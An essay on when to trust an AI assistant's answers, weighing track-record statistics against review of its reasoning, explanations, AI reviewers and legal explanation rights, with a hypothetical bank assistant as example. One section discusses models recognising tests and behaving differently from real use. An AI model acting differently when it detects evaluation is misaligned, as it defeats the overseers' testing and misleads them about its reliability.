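| Failures in 1,000 trials | 95% upper bound | Failures per million at that rate |
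|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 17,000 |

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record of 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

The bound also treats all failures alike. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses Paul Humphreys's objection that a single error can be serious enough to make people stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the average. A face recognition program with a nearly perfect record might, for example, lead a court to convict an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate, so people can guard against them by setting better conditions for relying on the system. This is sensible advice, but the missing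 indicator is much easier to identify after the error than before it. The bank could at least count ruinous recommendations separately from mildly unsuitable ones and require a far lower bound for the ruinous ones.

### Which cases the record covers

Every answer belongs to many classes of cases, each with its own success rate. If a man sees a maple tree from his window on a sunny afternoon, the process behind his belief could be perception, sight, or the sight of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. A theory that justifies beliefs by success rates, such as Goldman's, needs a way to choose which rate counts. Conee and Feldman raise this objection, known as the *generality problem*, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*.

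For the bank, the choice can change the result enormously. Suppose it has 1,000 clean trials, and a new customer belongs to every class in this table:

| Class of customers | Clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Those earning under 3,000 a month | 150 | 2% |
| Those who are also self-employed | 20 | 14% |
| Those who also plan to move within two years | 4 | 53% |

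The record as a whole looks excellent, but it offers almost no evidence about customers like this one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, which is to include only features that play a causal role in forming the belief. The colour of the man's socks has no effect on what he sees, so "sight while wearing green socks" isn't a relevant class. An investigator can test whether a feature, such as employment status, affects BankGPT's recommendation by changing it and running BankGPT again. This helps, but it misses features that the assistant wrongly ignores. If the assistant ignores a customer's plan to move house, changing the plan won't change the recommendation, even though ignoring it may be why the advice is bad. The bank also needs mortgage specialists to identify which features ought to matter, because the record doesn't show that.

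### When the conditions or the model change

In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its guidance software reused a part that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number representing its horizontal velocity became too large for the 16 bits the software had set aside for it. Durán explains that the engineers had not adequately checked that the part suited the new rocket.

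A change of place can matter as much as a change of rocket. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and did well in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. (The local doctors may have been wrong in some of these cases, so disagreement with them isn't a perfect measure of error.)

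Relying on a prediction can change the conditions that made it accurate. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had given these patients more intensive care. If a hospital gave them less care because of the prediction, it would remove the reason their risk was low.

A reliabilist can reply that these cases only require people to state the conditions along with the success rate. This works if somebody notices when the conditions change. A bank would notice a new lending law, but might miss a gradual rise in the number of customers with irregular incomes.

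The model can change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a related difficulty the *temporality problem*. Weather forecasts are better than they were 20 years ago, so their reliability depends on which years one counts. For an AI system, the relevant period may end with the latest update. If the bank's 1,000 clean trials are spread evenly over four versions, only 250 concern the current one, and its bound is 1.2%. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the bank doesn't know which trials to count.

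Fingerprints of the model and settings can solve that part of the problem, because they let the bank keep a separate record for each version. But starting from zero after every small fix would waste the old evidence, much of which probably still applies. There is no general formula for how much. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that people still don't understand well how stable human-AI teams' performance is when the AI changes.

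### Tests that the model recognises

The 3/*n* bound applies to real decisions only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption is less safe for a language model than for a fuel gauge, because the model may notice that a question looks like a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

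This finding removes a reason for trusting the test results, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a model can recognise a test and still behave normally. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of cases it takes for tests and in 2% of real ones. It would have about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but would give bad advice to about 20 of its first 1,000 customers. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

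One remedy is to build the record from real decisions, with underwriters judging a random sample of recommendations afterwards. Customers' conversations aren't tests, so BankGPT can't detect that it is being tested. But the failures that the bank needs to count then harm customers. The bank can reduce this harm by having the underwriters check the sampled recommendations before customers act on them, provided that the conversation contains no sign of which ones they will check.

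### The person who relies on the answer

A model's success rate can differ from that of the people who use it. Schmidt and Blatt illustrate this with a rescue robot that helps police officers explore dangerous buildings. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer might conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. So the same label can produce a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

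Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the process whose reliability matters must include the person. They also argue that the success rate people should demand depends on what is at stake. A system that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to sort holiday photographs, but not to decide whether a room contains a bomb. Most users can't make these judgments themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want to leave much of the assessment to certifiers and industry standards. A customer could then rely on a certificate for BankGPT, but the certifier would have to test BankGPT with people like her.

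Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism to human-AI teams. A team achieves *complementarity* if its error is lower than that of either the person or the AI alone on the same cases. For example, if a loan officer misjudges 12% of applications and BankGPT misjudges 8%, they achieve complementarity by misjudging 5% together. A team that misjudges 34% also achieves it if the officer alone misjudges 40% and BankGPT 35%, even though the team is still wrong about a third of the applications. An overall gain can also hide worse results for one group of customers, or take so much of the officer's time that it isn't worth having.

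Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as one of several reliability indicators and recommend reporting it with others, such as how stable the team's performance is after updates. For the bank, this means testing the loan officers and BankGPT together. If the officers approve whatever BankGPT suggests, the bank's formal human oversight adds nothing to its success rate.

### Average reliability and a single complaint

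Even a perfect estimate of the team's success rate wouldn't show which answers are wrong. Ferrario and colleagues note that measures of past performance don't settle whether someone should now rely on the AI, on their own judgement or on another source. These measures are averages over cases whose correct answers people learned later.

Reliabilists can fairly reply that a justified belief can still be false. If BankGPT had a good record for similar customers, the customer in the mortgage case was justified in following its advice until the underwriters objected. Goldman's theory allows for this with a condition about *defeaters*, which are new reasons to doubt a belief that a reliable process produced. For example, a woman who thinks a vase is red should reconsider when a friend tells her that it is a white vase under a red light.

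The track record still counts after the complaint, but it counts for less. Suppose 1% of BankGPT's recommendations are unsuitable, and the underwriters object to 90% of the unsuitable ones and, by mistake, to 2% of the suitable ones. Among 10,000 recommendations, they would object to 90 of the 100 unsuitable ones and 198 of the 9,900 suitable ones. The chance that a recommendation they object to is unsuitable is therefore 90 out of 288, or about 31%. If 10% of BankGPT's recommendations were unsuitable, that chance would be about 83%.

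A better record makes it more likely that the underwriters are mistaken. But an investigator who has to decide whether this customer received bad advice can't rely on the 31% figure alone, and next needs to look at her income, her plans and what the assistant did with them.

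## Trusting the visible process

An investigator who asks what the assistant did with one customer's income and plans is looking past its average. People who want trust to rest on the visible process behind each answer can put their case as an argument with four premises:

1. The process behind this answer is on record.
2. The record shows what really determined the answer.
3. Someone competent will examine the record.
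4. Examination catches errors that a track record misses.

If all four are true, the customer has a reason to believe this particular answer that no success rate could give her.

A bank can record the process behind an answer if it puts enough effort into its logs. The record shows what determined a repayment calculator's result, but it shows much less of what determined a language model's choice between two products, because models often leave influences out of their written reasoning. That reasoning can still help catch mistakes. If it wrongly gives the customer's income as 26,000, the error is visible whether or not the model used that figure, but someone has to read the reasoning and notice it.

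### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people defer to such an AI will raise their score, even if they ignore what the explanation says.

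Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did worse than those who didn't.

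Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people often accept an AI's answer without checking it because checking the explanation can take as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. On harder ones, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to check, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when being right paid more.

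*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the fluent paragraphs that language models write, which neither of those teams did. In the study, 308 people answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answers, which were wrong half the time, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes with links to sources.

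*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested full chains of thought, which it calls reasoning traces. In the study, 125 people who had finished high school judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none.

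| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
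| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A helpful record would raise the first percentage and lower the second. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised both. Sources alone moved both in the right direction, but people who saw them still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. (Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why wrong answers did so well.)

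Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since people who read the traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce a gap of 13 or 14 points between two groups. The traces' effect on right answers is only just larger than that. The most promising result in the table, the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted when people saw arguments on both sides, could easily be due to chance.

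Readers judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, so being confused by a trace seems to have helped them by making them more cautious.

### The missing step is the hardest to see

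Some mistakes are much easier to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning about everyday moral situations, each described by a picture and a short text. They showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
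| None | 15.5% |
| An important step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

The question told readers to look for an error, so people who are just reading an answer may well notice fewer. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a reader reported an error fell by about 39%, which would lower a detection rate of 60% to about 48%. Readers' trust in the AI hardly changed, so they weren't aware that they had become less careful.

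Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. In mortgage advice, a typical omission would be the customer's remark that she expects to move house in two years. Reasoning that never mentions the move can be correct in every line, so a reader can notice the gap only by knowing what good mortgage advice takes into account or by comparing the reasoning with the whole conversation.

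People don't always reject an AI's answer when its explanation contradicts itself, even though the contradiction is visible on the page. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

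Examination therefore catches some errors that a track record misses. If a bank knows only that its assistant is right 99% of the time, it can't tell that one customer's income has an extra zero, but a reader who compares two numbers will find the error. An omission may go unnoticed either way if the bank has had few customers with the same plans and the reader doesn't think to ask.

Readers also raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of the bank's recommendations leave out something important, and its reviewers do as well as Park and colleagues' participants. Among 10,000 recommendations, they would flag 39 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,535 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. Mortgage specialists would surely do better than members of the public judging moral dilemmas, but they would face the same problem, which gets worse as the assistant improves and errors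 become rarer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that greater accuracy can itself make people trust a model blindly and stop checking. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible that a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for a month reads less carefully.

### Who will read it?

Suppose BankGPT becomes an agent that takes 200 steps of searching, comparing and calculating to reach a recommendation. At 30 seconds a step, a reviewer needs 100 minutes to read the record. If the bank makes 500 such recommendations a day, reading all the records takes about 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 104 people.

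The bank can read less, but each way of doing so can miss errors. Reading 20 of the 200 steps at random takes the reviewer ten minutes and has only a 10% chance of including the one bad step. Starting from the recommendation and tracing the record back to the steps it depended on is usually better. If there are 12 of these, the review takes six minutes. This catches a wrong income used in the calculation, but not a question that the assistant should have asked and didn't.

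A mortgage adviser could also ignore the record and work out a suitable product from scratch. If that takes an hour, it is quicker than reading all 200 steps, and the result doesn't depend on the assistant's reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments suggest that people sense this trade-off, so a record that takes longer to check than the task itself will mostly go unread.

People often skip even very easy checks. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources were one click away, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. Only 45 clicked on sources in all four tasks that offered them.

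Competence is also a problem. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that most people can't review how a computer made a decision about them, even if they can see everything. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly without any explanation, while those who said they couldn't solve it judged 47% correctly. With a reasoning trace, the second group reached 59%, so the trace may have helped, but it didn't make up for not knowing the subject.

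The bank still has good reason to read the record after a complaint. It then has one case to examine, a specific reason for doubt and a specialist who knows what to look for, and 100 minutes of work is minor compared with the harm of an unsuitable mortgage. Customers who never complain benefit only indirectly, because staff have a reason to be careful when they know that someone may read the record.

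### Letting another AI read it

A second model could check all 200 steps in seconds, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. But the bank then needs a reason to trust the second model. If it trusts the model because it has caught most errors in the past, the bank is still relying on a track record. The second model could also show its working, but then someone would have to read that.

Moving trust to a reviewing model can still be worthwhile, because its track record is much easier to establish. An engineer can plant a thousand errors in old records in an afternoon and count how many the reviewer finds, whereas finding out whether a thousand mortgages were suitable takes far longer. The count may overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors if those are subtler than the planted ones, or if the model recognises the test.

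The benefit also depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice in 2% of cases. If the reviewer misses one bad case in ten, 0.2% of customers still get bad advice. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant and misses six in ten, 1.2% do. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same flawed reasoning that people had read. The models were highly accurate at catching contradictions and made-up details, but far less reliable at noticing omissions. A person and a model reviewing the same record may therefore miss the same thing.

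Ordinary code can catch some omissions. If the bank decides that every recommendation must consider income, debts, deposit and plans to move, a program can reject any record in which one of these fields is empty. It can't catch the omission of a consideration that nobody put on the list.

An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval because they are easier to check. If it flags that step 41 uses an income of 26,000 when the customer wrote 2,600, a person can confirm the error in a few seconds without trusting the reviewer. To confirm that all 200 steps are fine, the person would have to read them all. It therefore makes sense to have the model search for problems, require it to point to the evidence for each one, and treat a lack of findings as weak evidence that there are no problems.

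### A rule fixed in advance

A visible process helps people check whether an answer is right. Some people also want it because they believe those affected by a decision are entitled to a rule that was set in advance and a way to contest how it was applied. Suppose a bank turns down a loan application from a woman who would in fact have fallen behind on her repayments. The decision was accurate, but if a manager made it because he disliked her surname, she still has a serious complaint, however well the bank predicts defaults.

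Kroll and colleagues call one part of this *procedural regularity*, which means that an authority makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They connect it to the American constitutional principle of due process, and want computer systems to guarantee four things:

- The same rule produced every decision.
- The authority fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about.
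- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- If chance plays a part, nobody with an interest in the result can control it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the program's code, the obvious way to show all this, is often not enough. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code, and the code of a machine learning system shows how the system learned, not the rule it arrived at. The code may also be out of date by the time anyone has studied it. Above all, an applicant who has read the published rule still can't tell whether the bank used it in her case.

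Publishing the process behind a decision isn't always necessary, and it can do harm. If the tax authorities published the signs they look for in a tax return, cheats would avoid them. A lender that published its methods and the inputs to its decisions would expose trade secrets and other people's finances.

Kroll and colleagues propose two tools that work even when the rule stays secret. The first is a commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope that nobody can read and the author can't swap later. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which suppliers can also use to show which model they ran without revealing its weights. For a bank that approves a loan if repayments are at most 35% of income, the procedure could work like this:

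1. Before applications open, the bank publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. For each applicant, it makes a second commitment to her data and a third to the decision.
3. It publishes a proof that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the decision in the third.
4. Every applicant checks that the first envelope is the same one that everybody else received.
5. If someone goes to court, the judge can order the bank to open the envelopes.

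Suppose the applicant earns 2,600 a month and the repayment is 780, or 30% of her income. The rule requires approval. If an employee rejects her anyway, no valid proof exists, because the contents of the three envelopes are inconsistent. The employee could make them consistent by entering an income of 2,000, which would raise the share to 39%. To prevent that, the bank has to give each applicant the key to her own data so that she can check what is in the envelope.

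The random draws need separate protection. In an earlier example, BankGPT recommended a tracker mortgage with a probability of 24%. If the bank earned more from trackers, it could run the assistant ten times and keep a run that recommended one. The chance of getting at least one such run is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%, and the chosen run would pass any replay. Kroll and colleagues propose computing the random draws from a seed that the decision-maker can't choose alone. The seed could combine a number the customer types in with one that the bank committed to beforehand.

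Procedural regularity guarantees little, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, because a bank can apply a foolish or discriminatory rule with perfect consistency. It guarantees even less for a language model, where the "rule" consists of the weights, the template and the settings. The bank can prove that it used the same ones for everybody, yet two customers with identical finances may get different advice because one wrote "I might move" and the other "moving is possible". The bank has then followed the same procedure for both customers without treating them alike, and nobody can state the rule well enough for either of them to challenge it.

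### The right to an explanation

European law entitles people to information they can use to challenge automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns CK, a woman who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

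The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the decision. The right is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

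An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had given CK, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The court held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is good enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

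The bank therefore couldn't satisfy this right by sending a customer the full audit trail. An auditor needs all 200 steps, but she needs a short and true account, for example: "With an income of 3,000 instead of 2,600, the assistant would have recommended product 512." The bank can check that sentence by running the assistant again with the higher income. It can't safely copy the sentence from the model's own account of its reasons, because the law asks for the procedure that the bank actually applied and the model may describe a different one. (BankGPT itself may fall outside the ruling, since human loan officers make the final decision.)

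Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, doubts that a right to individual explanations solves much. An individual explanation doesn't show whether a system treats whole groups unfairly, and it can be a "just-so" story that makes a bad system look reasonable. For example, a credit model might learn that people in expensive clothes repay their loans more often. It could then give every applicant an accurate explanation that mentions clothes and still be unfit for use. Kroll would prefer rules that make organisations test their systems properly and disclose their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking a system adequate.

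Kroll is right that these problems need someone who can look across many cases. An applicant who checks her own decision also has no reason to report an error in her favour. But an explanation lets her object that the bank has her income wrong, which a published test report does not. CK's demand for an explanation, for example, exposed the contradiction between what the agency told her and what it had done.

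### A forecast, a scan and a mortgage

How much weight the visible process deserves depends on the kind of answer. Three cases show how far apart the two grounds of trust can be:

| | One-off forecast | Radiology reading | Mortgage recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Almost none | Thousands | Many, but few like this customer |
| When people learn the truth | Once, perhaps years later | Often within weeks | Slowly, and only in part |
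| What a reader can check | Sources, assumptions, arithmetic | Whose scan it is, which version read it | Income, eligibility, repayments |
| Cost of a 100-minute review | Small | Far more than reading the scan again | Reasonable after a complaint |
| Does someone need to contest it? | Seldom | Yes, through a second reading | Yes, by appealing to a rule |

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a new kind of carbon tax will still be in force in ten years. There is no series of similar taxes on which to score the system's forecasts, and its record on other political questions is some evidence, but perhaps not much. The government therefore has to rely mostly on the visible process. Since the decision may involve billions, it can afford to have several specialists spend days checking the sources and assumptions. They might find that the forecast depends on an opinion poll from the wrong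 country, which they couldn't have learned from a success rate. Even if they find nothing wrong, they could easily have missed something the system left out.

A hospital can check a system that looks for tumours in chest scans by comparing thousands of its readings with later biopsies, separately for each scanner and group of patients. A written justification for one reading adds little to that evidence and might persuade a tired doctor to accept a mistake. It is quicker and safer to have a second radiologist read the scan without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital still needs a log, mainly to confirm that the system read the right patient's scan and that the version in use is the one the hospital tested. Fairness is a weaker reason to examine the process here, because a patient wants to know whether she has a tumour, not whether the hospital applied the same rule to everyone.

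Different parts of the mortgage recommendation need different treatment. Anyone can check this customer's income, the eligibility rules and the repayments, so the assistant's success rate is a poor reason not to. The record is less help in judging whether product 507 suits her better than 512. The bank would learn more about that from the assistant's results with other customers who planned to move, and if there are only four of them, the bank should ask an adviser. If the bank then refuses her a loan, she also needs to know which rule it applied and how to challenge the decision, even if the assistant has never been wrong about anyone like her.
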